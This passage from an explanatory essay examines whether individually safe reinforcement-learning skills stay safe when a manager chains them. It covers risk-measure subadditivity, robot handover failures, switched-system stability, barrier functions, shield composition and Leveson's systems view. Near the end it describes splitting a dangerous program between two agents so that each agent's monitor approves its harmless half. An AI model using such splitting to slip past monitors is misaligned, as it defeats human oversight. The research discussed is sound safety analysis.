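The manager is also restricted slightly more than it would be by a plain menu of skills. It selects a skill by sending the worker a code of four numbers. Many possible codes don't match anyone's preferences, so Lin and Brown cap the codes and discourage unusual ones. When they weakened that discouragement, task reward rose and safety got somewhat worse, so some of the safety came from limiting the manager. Safety was still far better than without the method.

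They tested the method on six simulated control tasks. In Reach, a ball had to find a target while avoiding six randomly placed hazards. In Run and Circle, the ball had to move at a set speed without crossing boundaries. In the other three tasks, a simulated ant, swimmer or cheetah had to move as fast as possible in a given direction without breaking a speed limit. The skills had not been trained for many of the goals. For example, the Reach skills were learned from preferences for the four corners of the map, but the manager had to reach targets anywhere on it. A program, rather than human raters, generated all the comparisons from known reward functions.

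The table gives the average total violations. One baseline optimises only the task reward, and another has access to the true safety cost. Lin and Brown trained their skills in two ways, by first learning a reward from the comparisons and by learning directly from the comparisons.

| Task | Task reward only | True safety cost known | Skills via a learned reward | Skills learned directly |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
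| Reach | 2.2 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Run | 67.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Circle | 63.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Ant | 488.1 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 3.5 |
| Swimmer | 27.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Cheetah | 696.3 | 0.0 | 2.7 | 12.3 |

Averaged over the tasks, the two versions committed 2% to 3% as many violations as the agent that optimised only the task reward. They achieved 92% to 93% of the task performance of the baseline with the true safety cost. An agent that gave equal weight to the task reward and a single reward learned from everyone's comparisons had 5% of the violations and 82% of the performance.

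These are impressive reductions, but violations remained. In Reach, they were 17% and 7% of the task-only figure for the two versions, and the cheetah with directly learned skills still broke its speed limit about 12 times. The guarantee doesn't rule this out, because the experiments don't meet its conditions. In Reach, the goal reward is at most 1 per step and each comparison covers 16 steps, so K would have to exceed 32. Lin and Brown used 10 in every task because larger penalties made it harder for agents to explore. (The condition is sufficient and not necessary, so a smaller K may still work well.)

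They also tried a small language task in which the agent chose between two replies about pets, some of which contained harmful statements. The agent that optimised only the task reward chose a harmful reply 24% of the time. Theirs almost never did, although its task reward fell from 0.95 to 0.75. Each episode was a single choice, so this doesn't test a sequence of skills.

Lin and Brown acknowledge that their argument fails if safety is defined as a cost budget for the whole episode. In their two-step example, one skill incurs a cost of 1 at the first step and none at the second, and another skill does the reverse. Each skill alone stays within a budget of 1, but a manager that switches between them can incur a cost of 2. Running each skill for longer reduces the problem. If one skill runs for the whole episode, the budget holds, but the manager is no longer combining skills.

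### Which risks add up

In that example, the total cost is no more than the sum of the two budgets. Some risk measures don't guarantee even that. Suppose the manager runs two skills, each of which loses 100 with probability 0.04 and otherwise loses nothing.

Value at risk at the 5% level is the smallest amount that the loss exceeds no more than 5% of the time. For one skill it is 0, because a loss occurs only 4% of the time. If the two skills are independent, the chance that at least one causes a loss is 1 − 0.96² = 7.84%. The pair's value at risk is therefore 100, so the pair fails a test for zero value at risk that each skill passes alone.

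Conditional value at risk is the average loss in the worst 5% of cases. For one skill, four-fifths of those cases lose 100 and the rest lose nothing, so the average is 80. For the independent pair, both skills lose in 0.16% of cases, and a single loss fills the other 4.84%:

(0.0016 × 200 + 0.0484 × 100) / 0.05 = 103.2

This is well below 80 + 80 = 160. If both losses have the same cause and always occur together, the figure equals that sum, (0.04 × 200) / 0.05 = 160.

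For variance, the rule is

Var(X + Y) = Var(X) + Var(Y) + 2 Cov(X, Y)

where the covariance, Cov(X, Y), measures how far the two losses rise and fall together. Each skill has a variance of 0.04 × 0.96 × 100² = 384. Independent skills have a covariance of 0, so the pair's variance is 768. With a shared cause the covariance is also 384, and the total is 1,536, twice the sum of the parts.

| Measure | Each skill | Sum of the two | Independent pair | Pair with a shared cause |
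| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Expected loss | 4 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Value at risk (5%) | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Conditional value at risk (5%) | 80 | 160 | 103.2 | 160 |
| Variance | 384 | 768 | 768 | 1,536 |
| Standard deviation | 19.6 | 39.2 | 27.7 | 39.2 |

A risk measure is subadditive if its value for a combined loss never exceeds the sum of its values for the separate losses. Expected loss, conditional value at risk and standard deviation are all subadditive. Tasche (2002), in *Expected Shortfall and Beyond*, notes that the sum of the separate losses' conditional values at risk is an upper limit on that of the combined loss, even if nobody knows how the losses are related, and that the two are equal when a single cause drives the losses.

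Value at risk has no such limit at the same level, and it ranks these two pairs the wrong way round. With a shared cause it falls back to 0, although the pair now loses 200 whenever anything goes wrong. *Expected Shortfall as a Tool for Financial Risk Management* observes that textbooks tend to illustrate value at risk with normally distributed losses, for which the problem doesn't arise. A designer can get a valid limit by testing each of two skills at the 2.5% level instead of 5%, but with twenty skills the level would have to be 0.25%. Mankowitz and colleagues propose an extension that gives each skill its own reward target, which would have the same problem. Two skills that each reach their target 95% of the time may both reach their targets only 90% of the time.

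Conditional value at risk is often simplified to the average of all losses at or above the value at risk. *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall* (Acerbi and Tasche, 2002) shows that this shortcut can fail to be subadditive when losses come in discrete amounts. Here it gives 4 for each skill, because the value at risk is 0 and the average includes every outcome, but about 102 for the independent pair. Hiraoka and colleagues state their limit in the shortcut form but train with a formula that gives the correct figure of 80 for each skill.

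All these sums assume that a skill is as risky in the sequence as it was in testing. Suppose crossing a room always costs 80 from the left side, and from the right side costs 100 with probability 0.04 and 0 otherwise. The conditional value at risk over the worst 5% of cases is 80 from either side. But if the previous skill leaves the robot on each side half the time, it rises to 88, because the worst 5% now consists of 2% that cost 100 and 3% that cost 80. Variance can be understated by even more. A skill that always costs 0 from the left and 100 from the right has no variance from either side, but a variance of 2,500 if both sides are equally likely.

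Expected cost doesn't have this problem. If a skill stays within its budget from every state where it can start, it also stays within budget for any mixture of those states the manager produces. The same is true of hard constraints. *Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (2025) relies on this. Its workers obey limits that keep the state inside a safe set, and it presents a theorem that the whole hierarchy is safe if the skills are executed safely.

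The other measures depend heavily on whether the manager chooses skills that fail together. The expected loss is 8 for both pairs in the table, so a reward-only manager has no reason to prefer the independent pair. It may even favour skills with a shared weakness. If the fastest way to do each part of a delivery relies on hard braking, a manager rewarded for speed will pick all of those skills, and a wet floor will affect them all.

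The gap widens in longer sequences. A sequence of twenty such skills has a conditional value at risk of about 305 if the skills fail independently and 1,600 if they always fail together. Testing each skill separately, with the floor's friction redrawn for each test, would give 80 for every skill in both cases. A designer who has only those tests must allow for 1,600, which may rule out sequences that are fairly safe. A tighter figure requires measuring losses over whole sequences, and the manager determines which sequences occur.

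## The view that skills combine safely if their start and end conditions match

On one view, safe skills sometimes combine badly, but designers can prevent this by making sure that each skill ends only in states where the next can safely begin. The warehouse robot's doorway is an example of what goes wrong without that condition.

Suppose the warehouse is a grid and the robot can reduce its speed by at most 1 cell per step at each step. "Drive to the doorway" ends with the robot in the doorway, moving at 3 cells per step. A stack of pallets begins 2 cells further on. Even braking as hard as it can, the robot would move 2 cells in the next step and 1 in the step after, so it needs 3 clear cells to stop. It has only one, so it hits the pallets in the next step.

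Neither skill looks faulty on its own. The first ends before the robot reaches the pallets, so it never touches them. Engineers trained the second, "cross the room", with the robot at rest in the doorway, and from there it steers around the pallets every time. But neither the first skill's end condition nor the second's start condition specifies the robot's speed, so the manager can run the second skill after the first even if the robot is still moving.

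The obvious repair is to narrow the start condition of "cross the room" to speeds of at most 2 cells per step, from which the robot can still stop in time. That makes the skill safe from every state in which it may start, but it doesn't save the robot. The robot still arrives at 3 cells per step, and now the manager has no skill that it is allowed to start. "Drive to the doorway" has to change too, so that it ends at a speed the next skill can handle. (Safe option-critic, whose end conditions have no safety term, would not learn this from its penalty.)

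A manager that can interrupt skills creates many more handover states. Suppose the robot also has a skill for putting a box on a shelf, which ends when the whole box is on the shelf. If a more valuable order comes in while half the box is still over the edge, a reward-only manager may switch to "drive to the doorway", and the box falls. This can happen even if the two skills' conditions match when each skill ends normally. If the manager can interrupt at any moment, every state that a skill passes through is a possible handover state, and the designer has to check all of them.

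### What happens when robots chain skills

Robotics researchers mostly know the handover problem as a cause of failed tasks. Lee, Lim and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Skill Chaining for Long-Horizon Robot Manipulation via Terminal State Regularization*, trained a simulated robot arm to assemble a table and a chair. Each job took four skills, one for each part attached. In the initial training, the starting positions of the parts varied by only 2 cm and 3 degrees in either direction. A skill trained this way often fails if the previous skill has left the parts outside that range. The arm returned to its home position between skills, so the mismatch came mainly from the position of the furniture.

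An older remedy is to train each skill further on the states in which its predecessor ends. Lee and colleagues found that this can make the range of starting states unmanageably wide. A skill that handles a wider range of starting states also ends in a wider range of states, so the next skill has to handle even more. In the chair task, the arm learned the first three steps this way but not the fourth.

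Their own method, T-STAR, adds a network that learns to distinguish the states where the current skill ends from the starting states that lead the next skill to succeed. The current skill then gets extra reward for ending in a state that the network classifies as a good starting state. This raised the success rate from 0% to 56% for the chair and from 59% to 87% for the table.

*Value-Informed Skill Chaining for Policy Learning of Long-Horizon Tasks with Surgical Robot* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) argues that matching each skill to the next one is not enough to make the whole task succeed. In one of its tasks, a robot arm picks up a small block and hands it to a second arm, which places it on a peg. The block can be at an angle that allows the handover but makes the placement fail. Huang and colleagues therefore estimate the probability that the whole task will succeed from each state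 in which a skill might end. A separate policy gives each skill a target that leads it to end in a state with a high estimate.

| Simulated task | Number of skills | T-STAR, adapted to these tasks | Estimating success of the entire task |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Move a block between two arms and onto a peg | 3 | 68% | 85% |
| The same, with a rotation at the end | 3 | 65% | 82% |
| Open a panel, place an object behind it and close it | 4 | 45% | 57% |

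On the first task, an intermediate version that matched only neighbouring skills succeeded 66% of the time, and another that took account of the matches between all later skills succeeded 76% of the time. On a real surgical robot, motions generated in simulation completed the same task in 16 of 20 trials.

This objection applies more to how engineers measure a match than to matching itself. Checking neighbouring skills would be enough if the start condition for handing over the block contained only states from which the skill succeeds and leaves the block at an angle the next skill can use. Each start condition would then already account for everything that follows. A network that compares typical starting states with typical end states only approximates such a condition.

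Newer robots, which use large models trained on images, language and actions, have the same problem. *Long-VLA* (2025) reports that such a model does worse at an individual task when it performs several in a continuous run than when it starts each one afresh. Rui, Zuo and colleagues found a much larger gap in simulated housework (*Diagnosing Semantic Handoff Failures in Agent-Orchestrated Vision-Language-Action Skill Composition*, 2026). When each skill started from a clean state, success rates ranged from 67% for closing a door to 100% for opening one. When a planning agent chained the same skills to do ten chores, the robot completed an average of 19.5% of the steps in each chore's reference plan.

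Part of this drop comes from small risks adding up. The skills succeeded in 90 of 104 isolated tests, or 87%. If every step of a 12-step chore had that chance of success and the robot stopped at its first failure, it would complete about 44% of the steps on average. On the three 12-step chores, it actually completed 22%, 8% and 0%. The comparison is rough, because the samples are small and Rui and colleagues scored the isolated tests and the chores differently. Still, it suggests that the handovers caused much of the drop.

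Rui and colleagues give the example of a robot that opens a door successfully but, in doing so, moves the next object out of its cameras' view. A check that the door is open would still pass. They tried a stricter check after the robot moved to an object, requiring the object to be within reach and not just in the same area. This exposed 12 more cases where the robot was not ready for the next skill, and it let the robot complete the plan for turning on a radio. But the most common problem was still that a skill could not carry out its movements from the state the previous skill had left, which no check can fix. They suggest training skills on such states and generating each check from the next skill.

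Researchers are trying other repairs. *Demonstration-Free Skill Composition for Navigation and Manipulation* (2026) saves the simulator states in which one skill succeeds and trains the next skill from those states. *SkillWeave* (2026) leaves the later skill unchanged and steers the end of the earlier one towards states the later one has seen, with a time limit in case it can't reach them. *Diagnosing and Recovering from Observation-Space Shift at Long-Horizon Skill Seams* (2026) adds a skill that puts displaced objects back when progress stalls, and then the chain resumes.

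All these figures measure whether a robot finished its task. A robot that leaves a chair leg on the bench has failed but harmed no one, and a robot could finish the chair after hitting someone. The results are still relevant to safety because a worker learns caution, like everything else, from the states it trained in. If it performs badly in an unfamiliar handover state, it may well be less cautious there too. But this is an inference, and a method that improves task success won't necessarily improve safety. T-STAR rewards a skill for ending where the next skill is likely to succeed, even if the next skill does so dangerously.

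### Stable parts and unstable switching

Control theory has a similar problem. A system is stable, roughly speaking, if its errors die away over time. A switched system consists of several subsystems and a rule that determines which one is active at each moment, much as a manager determines which skill is running. Such a system can be unstable even if all its subsystems are stable, which San Martín and O'Farrell (2009) describe as well known in *A general stability criterion for switched linear systems*.

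A small example shows how this happens. Let the state be a pair of errors (x, y), and let each subsystem multiply the state by a matrix at every step:

A₁ = [[0, 2], [0, 0]] and A₂ = [[0, 0], [2, 0]]

A₁ turns (x, y) into (2y, 0), and A₂ turns it into (0, 2x). Either one alone removes any error within two steps. For example, A₁ takes (0, 1) to (2, 0) and then to (0, 0). The error doubles before it disappears, and a manager that alternates between the subsystems switches after each doubling, before a second step with the same subsystem can remove the error. Starting from (1, 0), A₂ gives (0, 2) and A₁ then gives (4, 0). Each cycle multiplies the error by 4, so after ten cycles it is more than a million times its original size.

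The problem goes away if the manager has to keep each subsystem running for at least two steps, because the first subsystem it picks then brings the error to zero, where the error stays. Control theorists call this minimum period the dwell time. *Stability of Bimodal Planar Linear Switched Systems* (Tripathi and Agarwal, 2021) cites a general theorem that if all the subsystems of a linear switched system are stable in this sense, a long enough dwell time makes the switched system stable.

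Restricting which subsystem can follow which also helps. Agarwal (2017), in *A Simple Loop Dwell Time Approach for Stability of Switched Systems*, represents the permitted switches as arrows between subsystems. If the arrows form no loops, the system can switch only a limited number of times before it settles in one subsystem, so it is always stable if its subsystems are. If there are loops, setting a minimum total time for going round each one is enough to ensure stability. The system can then pass quickly through some subsystems if it stays longer in others. Start conditions could play a similar role for skills, because they limit which skill can follow which.

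The analogy is limited because stability concerns long-run behavior, and a robot can crash long before that. If there is a wall at x = 1.5, A₁ hits it on the first step from (0, 1), whatever the dwell time. San Martín and O'Farrell also give an example that spends twice as much time in unstable subsystems as in a stable one, and its errors still die away. Stable subsystems are therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for the combined system to be stable.

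A dwell time restricts the manager. The alternative is to find conditions on the subsystems that make every switching rule stable. San Martín and O'Farrell call this desirable in practice but note that the known conditions can be restrictive. For skills, such a condition is easy to state and can be proved sufficient in a few lines.

### When every sequence is safe

Let X be a set of states, and suppose that every skill available to the manager has two properties when it starts in any state in X:

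1. It breaks no safety rule while it runs.
2. If it ends, it ends in a state in X.

If the robot starts in X, then every sequence of these skills is safe. The proof is by induction on the number of skills that have finished. Before the first skill, the robot has broken no rule and is in X. Suppose this is still true after n skills. Skill n + 1 then starts in X, so the robot breaks no rule during that skill, by property 1, and is in X when it ends, by property 2. The same is therefore true after n + 1 skills, and so after any number of them.

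The proof holds however the manager chooses skills, even if it considers only reward, chooses at random or tries to cause a crash. This is the guarantee in the optimistic view, except that it now depends on property 2, which concerns where skills end rather than how they behave while they run. The proof also assumes that a skill's starting state determines whether its run can break a rule, which is false for the ten-minute limit on the cold-store door.

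For the doorway, X should contain only states from which the robot can stop before it hits anything. From a speed of v, the robot needs

(v − 1) + (v − 2) + … + 1 = v(v − 1)/2

clear cells, which is 1 cell at speed 2 and 3 cells at speed 3. "Drive to the doorway" has property 1 but not property 2. "Cross the room" may lack property 1, because engineers tested it only from rest and X also includes arrivals at speeds 1 and 2.

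In practice, different skills need different start conditions. The same argument works if X is the set of all states in which at least one skill may start. Each skill must then be safe from every state in its own start condition and end in a state where some skill may start. The manager must start a skill only when that skill's start condition holds. Without the requirement on endings, the manager can obey the start conditions and still reach a state where no skill may start.

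If the manager can interrupt a skill after any step, property 2 has to hold after every step. The shelf skill cannot meet this requirement as long as X excludes states where a box is half over the edge. A designer could forbid interruptions during that part of the skill, or add another skill that safely finishes the job or takes the box back.

A safety estimate for a single skill usually covers only property 1. One example is the score that Ascari and colleagues use, which stops counting when the skill ends. For skill w in state s, it is

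P(safe | s, w) = E[P(safe | s, a) · (β(s′) + (1 − β(s′)) P(safe | s′, w))]

Here a is the action, s′ is the next state, and β(s′) is the probability that the skill ends there. When the skill ends, the formula multiplies by 1, whatever state the robot is in.

Replacing the first β(s′) with β(s′) · x(s′) would fix this, where x(s′) is 1 for states in X and 0 for all others. The score would then be the probability that the skill runs safely and ends in X. It would still not depend on the manager, but finding X is hard.

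### When skills sometimes fail

Real skills rarely satisfy these properties with certainty. Suppose that, in a sequence of 50 skills, each has a 1% chance of either breaking a rule or ending outside X. The probability that at least one of them fails is at most the sum of the separate probabilities:

50 × 0.01 = 50%

This limit holds however the failures are related. The worst case is that they never coincide, so that each skill spoils a different 1% of the sequences. If the failures are independent, the probability is lower:

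1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 39.5%

The lower figure is also an upper limit if an engineer can show that the chance of failure is at most 1% from every state in X, not just on average. As long as nothing has failed, the robot is in X, so the next skill has at least a 99% chance of success regardless of what happened before.

Neither figure would be acceptable for most robots. To keep the total risk for 50 skills below 1%, each skill would need a failure rate of about 1 in 5,000.

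### Verifying skills one at a time

Neary, Samyal and colleagues (2023), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning Systems via Compositionality*, turned this kind of argument into a training method. Each of their skills has a set of entry states, a set of exit states and a time limit. They call a collection of skills "composable" if, for any two skills, the exit states of one lie entirely inside the entry states of the other or don't overlap with them at all. The skills available next therefore never depend on which exit state the robot reached.

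The manager can then plan on a small map of the task. On this map, skill c leads to the next point with probability p, and to a failure state otherwise. Neary and colleagues prove that if each skill succeeds from every entry state with at least the probability shown on the map, the real system completes its task at least as often as the map predicts. This holds for any plan the manager makes on the map.

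The running example is a labyrinth in which some rooms contain lava, and touching lava fails the task. The robot must reach the goal with probability at least 0.95. If the route had five rooms and all the skills were equally reliable, each would need to succeed about 99% of the time. The method calculates these requirements automatically and trains the skills to meet them. If a skill reaches its training limit and still falls short, the method caps the success rate it requires of that skill and recalculates the other requirements, which can lead the manager to take another route. In the experiments, the method chose routes that avoided difficult skills and never trained skills it didn't need. In one test, it also reused trained skills in a new environment and correctly predicted, before taking any steps there, that they would meet the target.

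This strongly supports the guarded view, although the manager can choose only skills whose entry conditions hold, and it picks a plan for its chance of success. A manager that considered only reward might prefer a riskier route. The theorem would still apply, but the probability of success predicted from the map might be much lower.

The theorem also requires each skill to succeed often enough from its worst entry state. Neary and colleagues acknowledge that this success rate can't be known exactly, so they estimate it by running the skill from different entry states. *Verifiable and Compositional Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2021), an earlier version of the work, suggests using Hoeffding's inequality to calculate how far off such an estimate might be. An engineer using this method needs about 15,000 runs to be 95% confident that the true success rate is no more than one percentage point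 below the observed one. If no run fails, a more specialised calculation shows that about 300 runs are enough to rule out a failure rate above 1% with the same confidence. These numbers are for a single entry state. A doorway that the robot can enter at any angle and speed has infinitely many entry states, so testing can't establish the worst case without some assumption about how performance varies between them.

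Timeouts are another limitation. If a skill runs out of time, the manager stops and the run counts as a failure in the map. A robot that stops in the labyrinth is probably fine, but a car that runs out of time halfway through a junction isn't, and the theorem doesn't cover what happens next.

### Skills that stay safe at every step

Barrier functions handle timeouts and interruptions more directly, because they keep the robot in X at every step, not only at the end of each skill. *HMARL-CBF* (Ahmad, Sabouni and colleagues, 2025) uses them for groups of simulated vehicles, each with a manager that chooses among skills.

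A barrier function b assigns a number to every state, which is negative if the state is unsafe and zero or positive if it is safe. The worker can take only actions that satisfy

db/dt + α(b) ≥ 0

where db/dt is the rate at which b changes, and α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. When b is large, it can fall quickly. As b gets closer to zero, the fastest permitted fall shrinks to nothing, so b never becomes negative. At each time step, the worker solves a small optimisation problem to find the best action that satisfies one such constraint for every nearby vehicle or obstacle.

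For the warehouse robot, b could be the clear distance ahead minus its stopping distance. The constraint would then slow the robot down in the corridor, well before the doorway, whichever skill was running, because all the skills share the same limit. The set of states where b is at least zero serves as X, and the robot is still in X if the manager interrupts a skill or the skill times out.

Ahmad and colleagues' safety theorem for the whole hierarchy requires the constraints to hold at the start as well. Each new vehicle adds a constraint, and they assume that this constraint holds when it first applies, meaning that no car is already too close to avoid when it comes into view. The guarantee also depends on an accurate model, as a shield's does, although they note that more robust barrier functions exist for uncertain models.

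In simulated traffic, the method achieved success and safety rates of at least 95%, better than the comparison methods. Those rates are impressive for crowded roads but lower than one would expect from a hard constraint. The simulator might sometimes break the method's assumptions. For example, a car that has crashed or arrived stays in place for two seconds as an obstacle, and a new car appears immediately. The manager's reward also includes a penalty for broken constraints, so the experiments don't show how the skills would perform under a manager whose reward lacks that penalty.

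### Safety controllers that block each other

When a worker has to satisfy several constraints at once, there may also be no action that satisfies them all, even if each constraint is reasonable and always permits at least one action.

Suppose the warehouse robot is moving too fast to stop before a fork in the corridor. One shield protects people and permits only a right turn, because someone is standing in the left branch. Another shield protects stock and permits only a left turn, because there are pallets in the right branch. Each shield is working correctly, and each also correctly allowed the robot to approach the fork at speed, because one branch was safe by that shield's own standard. But the safe branch was different for each shield, so the robot now has no permitted action.

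*Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications* (Corsi, Mallik and colleagues, 2025) describes how to repair such a combination. The method starts with the actions that both shields permit in each state. If a state has none, the method treats it as unsafe and removes every action that could lead to it. This may leave other states without any actions, so the method repeats the process until every remaining state has at least one. For the robot, this rules out approaching the fork too fast to stop. If the repair removes every state, no controller can satisfy both rules.

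The repair relies on each shield permitting everything that is compatible with its own rule. Corsi and colleagues prove that combining such shields never rules out a safe solution, but combining more cautious ones might. If the shield for people had blocked the right branch because it was designed to favor stopping, the combination could fail even though a safe route existed. Making individual shields stricter can therefore make them harder to combine.

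Corsi and colleagues developed the method for robots that discover obstacles as they move. Ten possible safety rules have 1,024 combinations, so preparing a shield for each combination in advance quickly becomes impractical. Instead, they prepare one shield per rule and combine the shields as needed. In their experiments, each update took between a fraction of a second and a few seconds, up to five times faster than computing a shield from scratch.

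Since the rules change as the robot moves, it also has to switch from one shield to another, and the new shield might not be able to handle the current state. Corsi and colleagues solve this by keeping the old shield until the robot is in a state that the new one covers, a rule that would suit skills as well. To make sure that the old shield can always continue, they have it treat everything the robot can't yet see as unsafe. This keeps the robot inside the area it has already observed, where a safe action is always available. The robot had no safety violations in their experiments, but if it never finds a state that the new shield covers, it stays where it is, safe but unable to finish its task.

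## The view that only the whole sequence can be judged safe

Matching start and end conditions protects a robot only if each skill's starting state determines whether running that skill can break a rule. Some safety engineers question whether anyone can judge a component's safety separately at all. Nancy Leveson, who studies system safety at MIT, made an influential case for this view in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011). She argues that safety is an emergent property, meaning that it belongs to a system as a whole and nobody can find it by examining the parts one at a time.

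### Reliable parts in an unsafe system

Leveson starts by separating safety from reliability. A component is reliable if it keeps doing what its specification requires, which an engineer can measure on a test bench. Safety is the absence of accidents, and it also depends on everything around the component. In one of her examples, a chemical reactor was safe only if its catalyst valve and water valve stayed in the right relationship. Each valve could work perfectly while the plant was in danger. She therefore considers it meaningless to call a valve safe without describing the plant around it.

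She adds that analysing a system part by part assumes each part behaves the same alone as it does among the others. The skill "cross the room" violates that assumption, because it is safe when started from rest but not when started at speed.

Leveson's main example of an accident without a failed part is the Mars Polar Lander, a NASA spacecraft lost while landing on 3 December 1999. She writes that the landing legs and the software both did what their requirements specified. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which managed the mission, set out the probable cause in its *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000).

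The lander unfolded its three legs about 1,500 metres above the surface, while still hanging from its parachute. Each leg had a sensor to detect the ground, but the jolt of unfolding usually triggered it for a few milliseconds. The software read each sensor every 10 milliseconds and recorded a touchdown after two positive readings in a row, so a false signal lasting 20 milliseconds or more would always be recorded as one. About a minute later, at 40 metres, the software checked for sensors that were stuck on and found none, because the jolt was over. But it had never erased the recorded touchdown, so it switched off the engines, and the lander hit the ground at about 22 metres per second.

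Engineers later unfolded the legs of a similar lander twice in Mars-like conditions, and JPL found that the false signals would have shut down the engines both times. But the lost spacecraft sent no data during its descent, so nobody can rule out other causes, as SpaceNews' *Testimony Before the House Science Committee* notes.

Leveson's description of the software needs a qualification, because the software met its own specification but that specification omitted a requirement for the whole spacecraft. The requirement was not to use the leg sensors' data until the lander was just above the surface, and engineers left it out when they wrote the software specification. JPL concluded that a test of the software alone would have caught the error if the specification had called for protection against these false signals.

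So the accident is weaker evidence for Leveson's view than it first appears. It shows that checking the parts fails if engineers check them against the wrong conditions, which people who want to match start and end conditions would accept. Leveson is still right that nobody could have worked out the missing rule from the software alone. Someone had to know that the legs unfold well before landing and that the jolt sets off the sensors.

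### When checking single steps is enough

Computer scientists make the argument precise by treating a safety rule as a set of allowed trajectories. Once a trajectory has broken the rule, nothing later can repair it. *Security Science (SecSci), Basic Concepts and Mathematical Foundations* (2025) puts this as "an unsafe history remains unsafe forever".

The simplest rules forbid one particular action wherever it occurs. *The Coarsest Precongruences Respecting Safety and Liveness Properties* (2010) begins with a rule of that kind and then generalises to any set of forbidden sequences. Testing each step separately works for the simple rules. For the general kind, it matches the rule exactly only if there is some list G of permitted steps such that

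a trajectory is in S ⇔ each of its steps (sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) is in G

where sₜ is the recorded state at time t and aₜ is the action.

No list of steps can match S if two allowed trajectories pass through the same recorded state and joining the beginning of one to the end of the other at that state breaks the rule. Every step of the combined trajectory comes from one of the originals, so any list that permits both originals also permits the combination. The same argument applies to skills, with each complete run counted as one step.

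Suppose the warehouse's cold store has an inner door and an outer door, with a small lobby between them. One skill opens the inner door and another opens the outer. The rules permit each skill, but if both doors are open at once, warm air gets in and spoils the stock. The robot's camera shows only the door in front of it.

On one trip, the robot opens the inner door from inside, drives into the lobby and stops in front of the outer door. On another, the robot starts in front of the outer door, with the inner door shut, and opens the outer door. Both trips are harmless, and both include the same recorded state, in which the robot is in the lobby facing a shut door. If the robot follows the first trip up to that state and then continues as in the second, both doors end up open.

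Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, gives the simplest version of this kind of case, in which two capabilities are each safe alone but unsafe together because a forbidden outcome requires both. Spera, who works for Minerva CQ and has a provisional patent on the method, presents this as the first formal proof for AI systems built from separate capabilities. He acknowledges that security researchers have studied the underlying observation for decades.

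In Spera's model, a system permanently keeps any capability it gains. A robot with both door skills would therefore count as unsafe even if it always shut one door before opening the other. Judging trajectories is less restrictive because it accounts for the order of events.

The tray example involves a longer delay. A robot carries a leaking bottle of solvent on a tray, unloads the bottle and returns the tray to the rack. A week later, it loads bread onto the same tray. The end condition of the unloading skill ("the tray is empty and on the rack") meets the start condition of the food skill. It would have been safe to carry machine parts on the tray after the solvent, or bread on a clean tray. But the recorded state before the second load is the same in both cases, an empty tray on the rack, so any list of permitted steps that allows these two sequences also allows solvent followed by bread.

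A list of approved skills does no better. In *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, Franco and Gershenson (2026) prove a result about pairs of communicating agents that is easy to adapt to trays. Suppose the warehouse has red and blue trays, and a manager uses one solvent skill and then one food skill.

| | Food on red trays | Food on blue trays |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Solvent on red trays | Unsafe | Safe |
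| Solvent on blue trays | Safe | Unsafe |

It is safe to put solvent on red trays and food on blue trays, or solvent on blue and food on red. To allow both arrangements, the list of approved skills has to include all four. But the manager could then put both solvent and food on red trays, which could contaminate the food. A shorter list could keep the food clean, for instance by leaving out every solvent skill, but the warehouse would have to stop shipping solvent.

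### Adding the missing facts to the state

Defenders of testing skills separately can reply that both examples leave something out of the state. The robot can record what is missing without storing its whole history, because two histories can share a record if exactly the same continuations are safe after both. How many times a tray carried solvent, or how long ago, doesn't matter, so one bit per tray is enough, set to 1 if the tray has carried solvent since its last wash and 0 otherwise. The doors also need one bit each.

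"Load food" can then start only if the tray's bit is 0, and the induction proof for matched conditions applies again. According to *Notes on Theory of Distributed Systems* (2020), computer scientists usually prove that a system is safe in the same way, by finding a condition that holds in every state the system can reach. Franco and Gershenson accept the reply in principle, writing that a group of agents is just a bigger agent if someone can see the whole group at once.

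The reply is mathematically correct, but the bit is awkward to maintain. The solvent skill has to set it, even though it doesn't affect that skill's own safety. An engineer testing the skill alone has no reason to ask for the bit, because the skill would pass every test without it. A washing skill has to clear the bit, but only once the wash is complete, because the manager might interrupt it halfway. If a person puts a leaking bottle on a tray, no skill sets the bit.

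A wrong record can also be worse than none. The Mars Polar Lander's software recorded a touchdown that had not happened and had no instruction to clear the record. The check at 40 metres tested the sensors but not the stored record. Engineers fixed the error for the next lander by adding one line that resets the record.

Even a correct record helps only if the worker can read it. One company's robot might carry the solvent and another's the food, and neither might have access to the other's data. Franco and Gershenson distinguish between what a monitor can compute and what it can observe. They split a dangerous program into two harmless halves and give each half to a different agent with its own monitor. Each monitor approves the half it observes, even if it could always recognise the complete program.

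The size of the state is less of an obstacle than it might seem, at least for the trays, because checking the start condition for loading one tray requires reading only one bit. Fifty trays need 50 bits, which have 2⁵⁰ combinations, or about 10¹⁵. That is too many for any method that works through every state in turn.

The choice of which fact to store matters here, because a memory of only recent states would fail. At ten readings a second, an eight-hour shift produces 288,000 states, and the solvent may date from an earlier shift. Cano and colleagues prove a related limit for rules about quantities such as speed and acceleration. For every k from 2 upwards, there is a rule that a controller can enforce if it remembers the last k states but not if it remembers only k − 1, so no fixed length of memory is enough for every rule.

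### Hazards that nobody listed

A designer will add a bit for solvent only after thinking of solvent. This seems to be the most serious practical problem with the reply, and better memory doesn't help.

Low and Kumar offer a partial way around it. With their learned summary of the past, designers can respond to a new unsafe pattern by labelling examples and retraining the network, instead of redefining the state. But someone still has to recognise the harm to label it. The network also needs unsafe examples, which Low and Kumar collected by training an agent without safety constraints. That is acceptable in a simulator but not in a warehouse that handles real food. Their training objective only keeps the share of safe trajectories above a threshold, so it does not rule out unsafe ones.

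Judging whole sequences has the same weakness if the judge works from a written rule. A person who doesn't know that the solvent is poisonous will approve the whole sequence as readily as each step. Running the sequence for real, however, can produce the harm, or at least something odd, even if nobody predicted it.

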